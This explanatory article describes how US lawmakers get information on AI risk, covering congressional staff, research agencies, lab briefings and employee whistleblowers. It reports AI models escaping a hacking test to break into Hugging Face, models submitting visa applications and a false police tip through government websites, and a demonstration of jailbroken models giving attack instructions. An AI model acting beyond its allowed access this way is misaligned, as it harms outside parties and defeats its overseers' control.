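# How US politicians learn about AI risks

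## How Congress is staffed and where its own AI knowledge comes from

US politicians rely largely on what other people tell them when deciding what to do about artificial intelligence (AI). Congress has 535 voting members, 100 in the Senate and 435 in the House of Representatives, and few of them have studied computing. Much of their concern is with frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Members hear about the risks of these models from lab employees, some of whom speak without their employer's approval, and from independent researchers, advocacy groups, hearing witnesses and voters. State legislators and candidates for office hear from many of the same people and usually have fewer aides to help them assess what they hear.

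Congress also pays for its own advice. Its aides and research agencies, and a few technically trained members, either put outsiders' claims about AI into a form busy politicians can use or don't pass them on.

### Who does what in a congressional office

Each member runs a separate office, and the employees there, the staffers, do most of the reading and take most of the meetings. One of the few public accounts of what happens when AI comes up is by Orpheus and hath, in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue between two users of the forum LessWrong. Orpheus was then working on policy at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, and had some 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June 2023. By Orpheus's understanding, influence in an office usually runs in this order:

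- The chief of staff manages the office and advises the member on everything, politics included.
- The legislative director oversees the member's work on bills and votes.
- Legislative assistants each cover a set of subjects. They follow bills, write memos and meet visitors.
- Legislative correspondents answer the mail from constituents and often help with a subject or two.
- Interns and fellows come last, though in some offices a trusted fellow is the expert on a topic and carries real weight.

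Congressional offices seldom have a staffer who works only on AI, so the subject normally falls to the legislative assistant who covers technology. Orpheus emailed technology staffers and mostly met assistants and correspondents, along with a few legislative directors. The whole trip led to introductions to only two members. A warning about AI therefore tends to reach a member second-hand, after a generalist has decided that it deserves the member's time.

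In 2023 those generalists knew very little about AI. They asked Orpheus what a large language model is (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), how many companies were building frontier models, and how Congress could regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Most were keen to learn but had many other priorities. About one office in ten was thinking of introducing an AI bill or taking a central part in someone else's. This account is more than three years old and gives one visitor's impression of people who chose to answer an email, and Orpheus concedes that staffers are polite to everybody.

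### How committees decide what moves

Committees have their own staffers, who work for either the chair or the ranking member, the most senior member from the minority party. These staffers cover fewer subjects than an aide in a member's office and usually know them better. They are also closer to the decisions about which bills advance. The chair, who comes from the majority party, largely controls which bills get a hearing and which go on to a markup, where the committee amends a bill and votes on it. Most bills never reach a markup. One chair's staff can therefore matter more than dozens of other offices to someone trying to explain an AI issue to Congress.

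A 2026 bill that funds Congress's own research agencies shows how legislation moves through committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) traces it through the House Appropriations Committee. A subcommittee approved it 5 to 4 on April 30, with no amendments offered. The full committee considered it on May 20. Representative Adriano Espaillat, a Democrat, proposed more money for the Government Accountability Office, whose analysts advise Congress on technology, but the committee rejected his proposal 33 to 27. The Republican majority also won every other recorded vote that day, and the committee approved the bill 34 to 28.

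No single committee is responsible for AI. The committees on commerce, science, the judiciary, banking and homeland security can each claim part of it. Some House Democrats want a select committee on AI, but according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, members of the existing committees may not want to give up jurisdiction.

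### The risks that politicians hear about

Most of what people tell politicians about AI risk concerns misuse, loss of control or harms that are already happening.

Misuse means deliberately using an AI model to do damage, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological or chemical weapons. Loss of control means people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The most serious version involves superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Some researchers think losing control of such a system could end in human extinction. Present harms include lost jobs, fraud using cloned voices or faked video, and damage to children who form attachments to chatbots.

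Concerns about AI misuse and loss of control overlap. In July 2026, a test at OpenAI led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. People associate this kind of damage with misuse, but Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, treated it as a case of models "going rogue", LaCasse reports.

AI risks also differ in how much existing law applies to them. In *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, Serena Booth, a computer scientist who advised the Democratic side of the Senate Banking Committee, calls it a common misconception that nobody meaningfully regulates AI. Booth cites the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which requires lenders to explain why they turn down a loan. Booth thinks this effectively rules out using deep learning for these decisions, because nobody can readily explain how such systems reach them.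 No statute of that age obviously covers loss of control, so legislators who take that risk seriously have less existing law to build on.

Outsiders find AI risks hard to judge because much of the evidence is in companies' unpublished test results, incident logs and models that the public cannot use. A congressional staffer can read what a lab chooses to release but cannot rerun its tests.

### The Congressional Research Service

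Staffers who want a neutral summary often go first to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), a part of the Library of Congress that acts as shared staff for every member and committee. Its analysts write reports on policy issues, set out the likely effects of different proposals, run seminars, testify and answer individual questions. CRS publishes its reports, but the memoranda it writes for individual offices are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often members ask it about AI risk or what they learn.

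According to the Library of Congress' *Fiscal 2027 Budget Justification* (2026), the Congressional Research Service (CRS) has $136.1 million for fiscal 2026 and funding for 641 full-time posts. In fiscal 2025 it used the equivalent of 591, a little over one person per member of Congress, to cover every subject on which Congress legislates. The Library wants $140.1 million for CRS in fiscal 2027. The request includes $1.6 million and five posts for CRS's part in a new AI platform, which would start with training a model on legislative data. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) reported that Robert Newlen, the acting Librarian of Congress, told House appropriators in March 2026 that without such a platform the Library "will be left behind, as will Congress". The platform may help analysts prepare briefings faster, but it would not by itself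 give CRS more people who understand frontier models.

### The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995

Congress once had its own agency for judging new technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett objected that committees too often took their expert advice from the scientists who had conceived a program and would spend the money if Congress approved it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* traces the argument from Bartlett's objection to the Technology Assessment Act of October 1972, which set up the OTA to give early indications of a technology's likely benefits and harms.

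OTA was designed to keep both parties invested. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, set policy and chose the director, who served as a nonvoting member. A committee chair or the board could request a study, or the director could start one after consulting the board. The board could also subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. OTA's assessments laid out the pros and cons of different options without recommending one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, later argued that members of Congress often prefer this to the consensus recommendations of the National Academies, the scientific bodies that also advise the government, because it leaves the choice to them.

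Over more than two decades, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other studies. Its subjects included missile defense, health care, waste disposal and, according to a tribute by Representative Amo Houghton that OTA reprinted when it closed, satellites and space systems. OTA was small. Its budget peaked at $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, about $33 million in 2019 dollars, and Congress capped OTA's staff at 143 for its last decade, though it also relied heavily on contractors.

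Critics complained, among other things, that OTA was slow and biased. The first charge had substance, because a study could take 18 months or more, and Congress had sometimes already voted by then. The charge of bias, which is harder to assess, centered on OTA's skeptical work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the agency's independence in a 1984 paper but accused at least one OTA division of putting the political goal of discrediting the program ahead of balanced analysis. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, replied decades later that OTA had simply seen that the technology would not work as claimed.

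In 1995, the argument that OTA duplicated other agencies' work prevailed. Ron Packard, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that controlled the funding, told colleagues that CRS and the Government Accountability Office could do the same work, though he admitted that OTA had done a good job. The new majority's pledge to cut legislative branch staff, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* records, also worked against OTA. Houghton tried to move most of OTA's analysts and money to CRS, but a Senate committee objected that a merger would harm CRS. The plan failed, and OTA closed.

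Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so reviving the office would take money and new appointments to its boards. The House approved $6 million for that purpose in its fiscal 2020 bill, but the final law provided nothing.

### The Government Accountability Office

The duplication argument looks weak in hindsight, because Congress spent the following decades rebuilding what it had shut. It gave the job to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which mainly audits federal agencies. In fiscal 2002, Congress paid for a pilot study on fingerprints and other biometrics at the border, and GAO completed 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019, the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that studies government, still found gaps in four of the six kinds of scientific support it examined.

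GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team in January 2019, nine months before the academy reported. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) puts the team at 49 people in 2019 and a projected 175 in 2025, with 42 PhDs among them. A separate Innovation Lab of 15 people gives hands-on help with AI. The team's main products are full technology assessments and two-page "Spotlights", which take about three months to produce. A Spotlight from March 2024 warned that tools for detecting deepfakes (faked images, video or audio) had limited success outside the laboratory.

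GAO also gives Congress technical advice, which is less visible but may matter more to a staffer with a deadline. Its experts gave such advice on AI at least 67 times in 2023 and 2024. They commented on 17 draft bills about AI and related subjects for eight committees and five members, and once gave a committee chair comments on an AI bill in under 24 hours. They also advised one committee's staff continuously for six months before a markup of several AI bills. More than 500 staffers registered for four GAO seminars on AI in 2022, and in early 2025 GAO was planning an AI boot camp aimed at new members.

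GAO concludes that it has substantially closed the gaps found in 2019. This is the agency's assessment of its own work, in a document written for the people who set its budget. The figures count services delivered and don't measure whether any member understood AI better afterwards.

*Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Orice Williams Brown, 2026) lists 44 technology assessments that GAO has finished or begun since 2019. Eight have AI in the title, on subjects such as drug development, medical diagnosis, storm forecasting and the training of generative models. No title mentions loss of control. An October 2026 report on GAO's *Science and Technology* page covers responsible use of AI at the Defense Department and recommends, among other things, that the department write a charter for its working council on the subject. This is routine and useful oversight of federal agencies, but it gives a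 member of Congress little help in deciding whether to believe a frontier lab's account of its own unreleased model.

Roll Call's *Library of Congress stares down a proposed budget cut* (2025) reported that a House subcommittee approved a cut of nearly 50 percent to GAO's funding in June 2025. The cut did not become law, and GAO's appropriation for fiscal 2026 stayed at $811.9 million, with 3,353 full-time posts agency-wide. But GAO's funding has been flat since 2024, so it has had to absorb higher pay and health costs. Brown, GAO's acting head, told senators in April 2026 that even the $860 million the agency wants for fiscal 2027 would pay for 3,210 posts, about a tenth fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024.

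### Members with technical training

A few members can judge some technical claims for themselves. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and founded a video game company. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, studied computer science at Stanford. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, worked for years as a particle physicist at the Fermilab national laboratory. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who used to sell cars, enrolled in a master's program in machine learning while in office. All four were elected to the current House, whose term ends on January 3, 2027. Lieu and Foster were still pressing AI proposals in September 2026.

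Their colleagues rely on them to explain AI and often to organize work on it. When House leaders set up a bipartisan task force on AI in 2024, they made Obernolte its chair and Lieu its co-chair, and Foster and Beyer both joined. The task force's December 2024 report gave other members a common starting point across many policy areas.

Obernolte and Lieu both have technical training but disagree on AI policy. Obernolte has argued for a national standard that would preempt, or override, many state AI laws. Lieu wants federal law to require a "kill switch" for shutting down a dangerous model, and repeated the call in September 2026. Colleagues who ask them for guidance can get sound explanations of how a model works, but different ideas about what to do.

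### How attention rose from 2023 to late 2026

According to Orpheus and hath, Congress had no settled views on AI in the spring of 2023. Orpheus had expected staffers to laugh at talk of extinction, but many thought it plausible and were glad somebody else was working on it. Few planned to do anything themselves. That May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading researchers and lab executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Visitors like Orpheus could now cite it. The House task force and a series of draft bills followed in 2024.

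By September 2026, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill with Ted Cruz of Texas and John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader. LaCasse cites a report from the news site Semafor in which people familiar with the talks said the main reason for them was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. Hawley was preparing an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI was emailing congressional offices to ask for a safety law. The midterm elections were two months away, and LaCasse thought the chance of passing such a law before then might be remote.

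## Briefings by company staff

Employees of the frontier labs had been briefing members of Congress for more than three years when OpenAI emailed congressional offices in September 2026. They have information about their models that Congress can't get from anyone else, and they decide how much of it to share.

### How a briefing comes about

Committees invite companies to brief them when studying a subject, and lawmakers ask for an explanation when something goes wrong. Companies also request meetings to present a new model or press for a law.

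A company that hasn't been subpoenaed can turn down an invitation or hold out for a setting it prefers. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips train and run most frontier models. He declined to testify at a public Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI on June 11, 2026, but had a private dinner with Republican senators. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained in its *Warren Statement on Nvidia CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* that Huang "can't find even an hour to answer questions from Congress in public".

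AI companies choose speakers to suit the audience. Chief executives meet senators, cabinet secretaries and the president. Policy staff talk to congressional offices from week to week and circulate proposals for laws. Chris Lehane leads this work at OpenAI, and Anthony Cimino leads federal affairs at Anthropic. Researchers take part when the subject is what a model can do. The House Homeland Security Committee's *MEDIA ADVISORY* (2026) lists Logan Graham among the witnesses at a joint hearing in December 2025. Graham heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests new models for dangerous abilities, and can answer questions about a test that a lobbyist would have to refer to colleagues.

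The setting affects who can check what the company says. Most hearings are open and produce a transcript. A private meeting leaves no public record unless someone who attended discusses it publicly. At a classified briefing, everyone except the members of Congress needs a security clearance, and repeating the contents can be a crime. This secrecy lets a lab describe a weakness in critical software, such as the software that runs a power grid, without alerting attackers. It also prevents most outside experts from hearing and challenging the lab's account.

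The company chooses what to present. It can demonstrate a model, show selected test results or just talk. It doesn't have to share the underlying records, such as the full logs of a model's actions during a test, and a staffer has no practical way to find out what is missing.

Congress still needs these briefings. In April 2026, Anthropic had a model that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public, and an academic or an advocate could only have guessed at what it could do. But the company has a financial stake in what Congress does next, and if only its staff have seen the model, nobody else in the room can point out that they left out a bad result.

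### Sam Altman's meetings in 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was the first lab leader to brief Congress on a large scale. In May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, he demonstrated the chatbot to about 60 House members of both parties at a dinner at the Capitol. Ted Lieu and Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican who became speaker later that year, hosted the dinner.

The next day Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired it, opened the hearing by playing a computer-generated copy of his voice. The senators were mostly friendly. Altman told them that the benefits of OpenAI's tools far outweighed the risks, and supported many of the reforms they proposed. He endorsed creating a new federal agency to license the development of the most powerful models.

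By 2026, Altman was giving different advice. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*, he told Congress earlier that year to fund AI testing instead of requiring government approval of models. The government would learn to evaluate frontier models but could not block them. Altman may have had good reasons to change his mind about licensing, but a member who had learned about the subject mainly from him would have struggled to tell whether those reasons were technical or commercial.

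### Two classified briefings in April 2026

On a Thursday in late April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave staffers of the House Homeland Security Committee separate classified briefings on new models with strong hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*.

Anthropic had kept its model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws. OpenAI had decided to release its own model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in tiers, giving some users access before others. Both companies were working to get the models to federal agencies. The staffers were therefore hearing about the models and the release decisions from the companies responsible for them.

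A committee aide described the briefings to Axios as "proactive engagement" on recent models. One subject was how the models affect the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The committee oversees the federal agency that helps utilities defend their networks. The briefings also touched on a new memo in which the White House accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. Such copying is a real concern for Congress, and discussing it also suits the labs, which want help protecting their products.

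OpenAI said the session was one of several it had held with House and Senate committees that week, along with one at the White House. Anthropic said it regularly briefs congressional staff on "model capabilities and their national security implications". Neither company told Axios what it had shown the staffers or what the staffers had asked.

Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the committee, has also held private roundtables with technology executives. He told Axios that such meetings help the committee spot risks and help Congress ask "the right questions". This is plausible, because a staffer who doesn't know that a model can find new security flaws in minutes will not think to ask a water company how fast it can repair its software. But a lab that briefs Congress can also steer it away from awkward questions, such as whether the lab should have built the model.

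Garbarino didn't name any specific risk that the committee had learned about, and he could hardly have done so because the briefing was classified. In his statement, he spoke of "productive partnerships" between industry and government and of protecting American AI development from China. He seems to describe the companies more as allies than as businesses that Congress may need to regulate.

In May the committee cited a briefing on Mythos Preview as part of the preparation for a public hearing on AI and cybersecurity on June 4. The four witnesses included a Google executive and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the labs set up.

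### The demonstration of jailbroken models

That same week, government researchers gave lawmakers a very different briefing. On April 22, the committee invited all House members to a closed-door demonstration of jailbroken models, which someone has manipulated or altered so that they no longer refuse dangerous requests. The presenters came from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a Department of Homeland Security research center.

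The House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026) reprints an account of the session. Members typed their own questions into American and foreign models, whose names the researchers concealed. NCITE distinguished "censored" models, such as Claude and ChatGPT, which have safeguards, from "abliterated" models, which have the refusal mechanism switched off. In NCITE's research, users had asked one of each to plan an attack on Washington's celebration of America's 250th anniversary. The censored model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions.

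Garbarino asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, told reporters that what he saw was "very scary". Andy Ogles of Tennessee, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, was struck by how easily anyone could get most of these tools, and said Congress was "light years behind". Axios reported that the session gave members a new sense of urgency about regulating AI.

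The demonstration worked because members could watch safeguards fail instead of taking a company's word for it. It was less useful for judging how much danger those failures pose. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said the models had answered questions about how to make a nuclear bomb, but a quick and fluent answer can still be wrong, and few members of Congress could tell whether it was. Abliteration also requires a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish these for their leading models. Members therefore learned a good deal about models that anyone can download and alter, but little about the unreleased models the labs were describing to committee staffers in a classified room.

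### After the attack on Hugging Face

The labs' relations with Congress became more difficult in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. One of the models was still unreleased. The Next Web reported that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had spent part of that month promoting models from the same family to the White House.

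The hacking took place between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI published its own account on July 21, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports a later Hugging Face analysis, which found that OpenAI's models had been loose on the internet for more than four days before the attack. A lawmaker who relied on OpenAI alone would have heard about the attack later and in less detail.

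Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a technology policy center at Georgetown University, soon called on OpenAI to share "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. Forlini (2026) quotes her in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* and reports that AI executives were asking for the same thing. Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order the largest labs to slow or shut down their models.

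Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, arranged to meet both Altman and Huang in the last week of July. His spokesperson confirmed the plans but would not tell reporters the agenda. The Next Web said the public might never learn what came out of the meetings. Altman also expected to meet the Treasury and Commerce secretaries during the visit.

The two executives had different problems to discuss. Huang met Warner on July 28, and the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* (2026) reports that they talked about open-source models, which anyone can use and modify. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released a powerful one. Open-source models and export rules, on which Nvidia does much of its lobbying, have little to do with a lab losing control of its own model. A report that two executives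 are visiting a senator after an accident is therefore weak evidence that they will explain it.

Other lawmakers wrote to ask for explanations. On July 31, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing from Altman because they were worried that OpenAI's models had overcome their controls and that the company had apparently not noticed at the time. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, received a reply to his own letter on August 31 that referred him to a blog post, a technical talk at the Black Hat security conference and the findings of outside investigators. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for.

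OpenAI had published a lot by then, probably more than most companies would after a security failure. Casar's complaint was that OpenAI had chosen what to publish. A technical talk gives the company's interpretation of events, and other people could use the logs to reach a different one. Full logs might also have shown attackers how the models got in, so OpenAI had a legitimate reason for caution as well as a self-interested one. A congressional office can't easily judge how much each reason mattered without seeing what the company is holding back.

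In September, OpenAI turned from explaining the attack to proposing laws. On the 9th, the day of its email to Congress, Lehane published a four-part plan. According to LaCasse, it calls for mandatory national safety rules, support for some state laws, standards that the labs would agree among themselves, and global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". Alex Bores, a computer scientist in the New York State Assembly, replied to a post by Lehane that OpenAI's proposals were vague and that the company ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports this criticism and OpenAI's reply that it has worked with both parties, the administration and statehouses across the country.

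The labs also knew more than the public about the government's plans. In August, LaCasse writes, the White House gave a handful of technology companies an outline of its voluntary framework for testing frontier models. The White House still had not published the details in September, when more than two dozen AI safety advocates asked for them. A politician's office that wanted to understand the framework might have had to ask one of the companies the framework covered.

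Public anger did not make these visits hostile. More executives came to Washington at the end of September, after a weekend of headlines about AI agents breaking into outside systems. Gold (2026) predicted in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings* that the executives were "more likely to be fêted than reprimanded", because the Trump administration still opposed sweeping rules.

### The dispute over Anthropic's own incidents

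Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attended one of the gatherings with President Trump in late September. Around the same time, Anthropic found that its models had been using government websites in unauthorized ways. Amodei did not mention this finding at the gathering, according to Curi. Anthropic told federal officials about it on October 8 and published a report the following evening.

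The incidents were strange but apparently did little damage. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a model in testing sent the State Department 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said that nobody had hacked its systems. Philadelphia police said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide.

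Officials were angry about the timing. "They were hiding the ball," one told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. It also said it was helping the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on frontier AI, develop a process for reporting incidents. Other AI companies don't find the administration's process straightforward and want clearer rules too.

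Both sides have a point. The task force dates Anthropic's discovery to late September, so at least eight days went by before officials heard about it. It is unclear from Curi's account whether Amodei already knew when he met Trump. One reason for a lab to finish its review before reporting is that an early report can be wrong. Earlier in the year, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases of its models breaking into real systems, and found three. SecurityWeek reported that the search had missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for outside investigators. The batch contained a fourth case, from January. But the State Department could have started looking for fake visa applications without a finished review, as long as it knew there might be some.

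According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Anthropic's public report did not name the government bodies involved, because some had asked not to be named. The company judged Claude's behavior less severe than in earlier incidents and said it had restricted some of its models' internet access during testing. A State Department official and the Philadelphia police supplied the details reported in the news.

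The task force responded publicly that notifying the government "is not optional" and that companies must disclose incidents immediately. The task force did not say what would happen to a company that did not. The administration found out only when Anthropic chose to tell it, even though it already had a memorandum of understanding with the labs, which most congressional offices do not have.

By October, some lawmakers were tired of hearing from lab leaders. Several complained to Curi that executives switch between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in a single appearance. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said executives were "tripping over their own shoelaces" in trying to sell AI to the public. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei objecting to his "panic-inducing commentary".

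### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, a week after the disclosure, Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) notes that three people with knowledge of the effort had told Politico about it.

Anthropic confirmed the draft and at first stood by it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies" that the company had been proposing to federal and state lawmakers since June. Cimino added that federal policymakers had wanted to see what Anthropic's ideas would look like as a bill, and that the company had shared the text with a small number of offices already working on the subject. Few offices have a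 staffer who could write such a bill from scratch, so a request like this is unsurprising, but it also gives the company the first say on what counts as a serious risk.

The draft would have worked roughly as follows, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*:

- Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the labs' models. The labs could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result.
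- An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours.
- Commerce could ask a federal court to block a model, but only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- No other agency or official could suspend a model.
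- The bill would preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

Safety advocates, who had often seen Anthropic as an ally, were among the harshest critics. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced in July. Both would bring in outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft set no standards for them and let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

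Hashim also argued that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. The court would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or say what makes a model safe, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress. Hashim did like the draft's provisions on the labs' own security, and thought it dealt better than the FRONTIER Act with models that escape containment or automate AI research.

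Cimino defended most of the draft. He said that Anthropic had copied the threshold for harm from California law, and that a court should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model is large enough that the government could abuse it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, agrees that officials could misuse the power and says the government had already blocked one Anthropic model, Fable 5, in an ad hoc way. But he wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier models may be impossible to undo. He also points out that an evaluator chosen by the lab would probably be the government's only source of information inside it. If so, the draft would have written into law the problem that already limits briefings, which is that the government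 learns about a lab largely from people the lab picked.

Anthropic gave way on one part of the draft, the preemption wording, which Cimino conceded was "not precise enough". He promised a new version that would make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He said only that it was probably time to look again at the threshold for harm, and he offered further discussion about blocking models. According to Curi, the retreat added to distrust in Washington, where people had understood Anthropic to be broadly against preemption. The company says it opposes preemption unless Congress passes rigorous federal rules in exchange.

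Within four days of the leak, lawyers and advocates had publicly analyzed the draft and compared it with the rival bill, giving the offices that had received it an analysis they would otherwise have had to seek out. A staffer who received the draft in confidence could have asked the Government Accountability Office for comments, but would first have had to suspect a problem.

On December 7, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the language and that his team had gone too far by turning it into a complete document, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He called the wording on preemption too broad and admitted that he had not read the text. He also said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and that he planned to take part personally in its state and federal lobbying in the coming months.

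## Warnings from employees who speak for themselves

Some lab employees reach politicians without going through their company's policy staff. They resign publicly, sign open letters, testify, or talk quietly to a congressional office or a reporter. They can tell a politician what people inside the lab believe and how much pressure they work under, which a lobbyist has little reason to mention. They can seldom prove what they say because the evidence usually belongs to the company.

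### What employees can say and what holds them back

Lab employees normally sign confidentiality agreements that still apply after they leave. A researcher who resigns publicly can describe the mood, colleagues' motives and the general state of the science, but not an unpublished test result or the design of the next model. Legislators would most like to know which test a model failed and who decided to go ahead anyway, but revealing those details is most likely to bring a lawsuit.

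An employee who talks privately with a staffer can be more specific, stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions, but the company has no chance to rebut the story. Nobody knows how often such talks take place. A witness at a public hearing is named, commits a crime if they lie, and can expect the company to respond. A subpoena also makes it easier for employees to testify, because confidentiality agreements usually make an exception for evidence required by law.

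The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do it solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Much of what worries lab researchers is legal. An employee who thinks the company is training a model it can't control may have no violation to report, and therefore no protection under the act.

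Money can also keep employees quiet. Labs pay researchers partly in equity, which vests (becomes the employee's own) in stages, and people who hold shares in a private company usually need its cooperation to sell them. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been telling departing employees they would lose equity that had already vested unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Those who signed also couldn't reveal that the promise existed, so they couldn't explain their silence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause, and OpenAI released former employees from it. Until then, a politician could easily have assumed that OpenAI's former staff were silent because they had no complaints.

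### The letter and the hearing of 2024

A few weeks later, in June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six, all from OpenAI, withheld their names. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. They asked the labs for four commitments:

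- The company would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks.
- Employees could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
- The company would let staff criticize it openly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- The company would not punish people who went public with confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

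Kokotajlo and another signatory, William Saunders, also opposed their former employer over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. In August 2024, they wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and state legislators to rebut OpenAI's case against it. The next month, more than 100 current and former lab employees urged Newsom to sign the bill, but he vetoed it.

That September, the Senate Judiciary subcommittee that had heard Altman in 2023 invited four people who had left technology companies. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the senators that the leading labs were entirely serious about building AI as capable as people, which much of Washington still regarded as science fiction. The other three were David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta, Margaret Mitchell, who had worked at Google, and Saunders, who had been on OpenAI's technical staff.

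Two of Saunders's claims called for quite different responses from senators. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models. An investigator with access to the company's records could have confirmed or refuted that. He also thought it plausible that somebody would build human-level AI in as little as three years. No document could have settled that forecast, though his time at OpenAI made it better informed than most.

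### "Pacing the Frontier"

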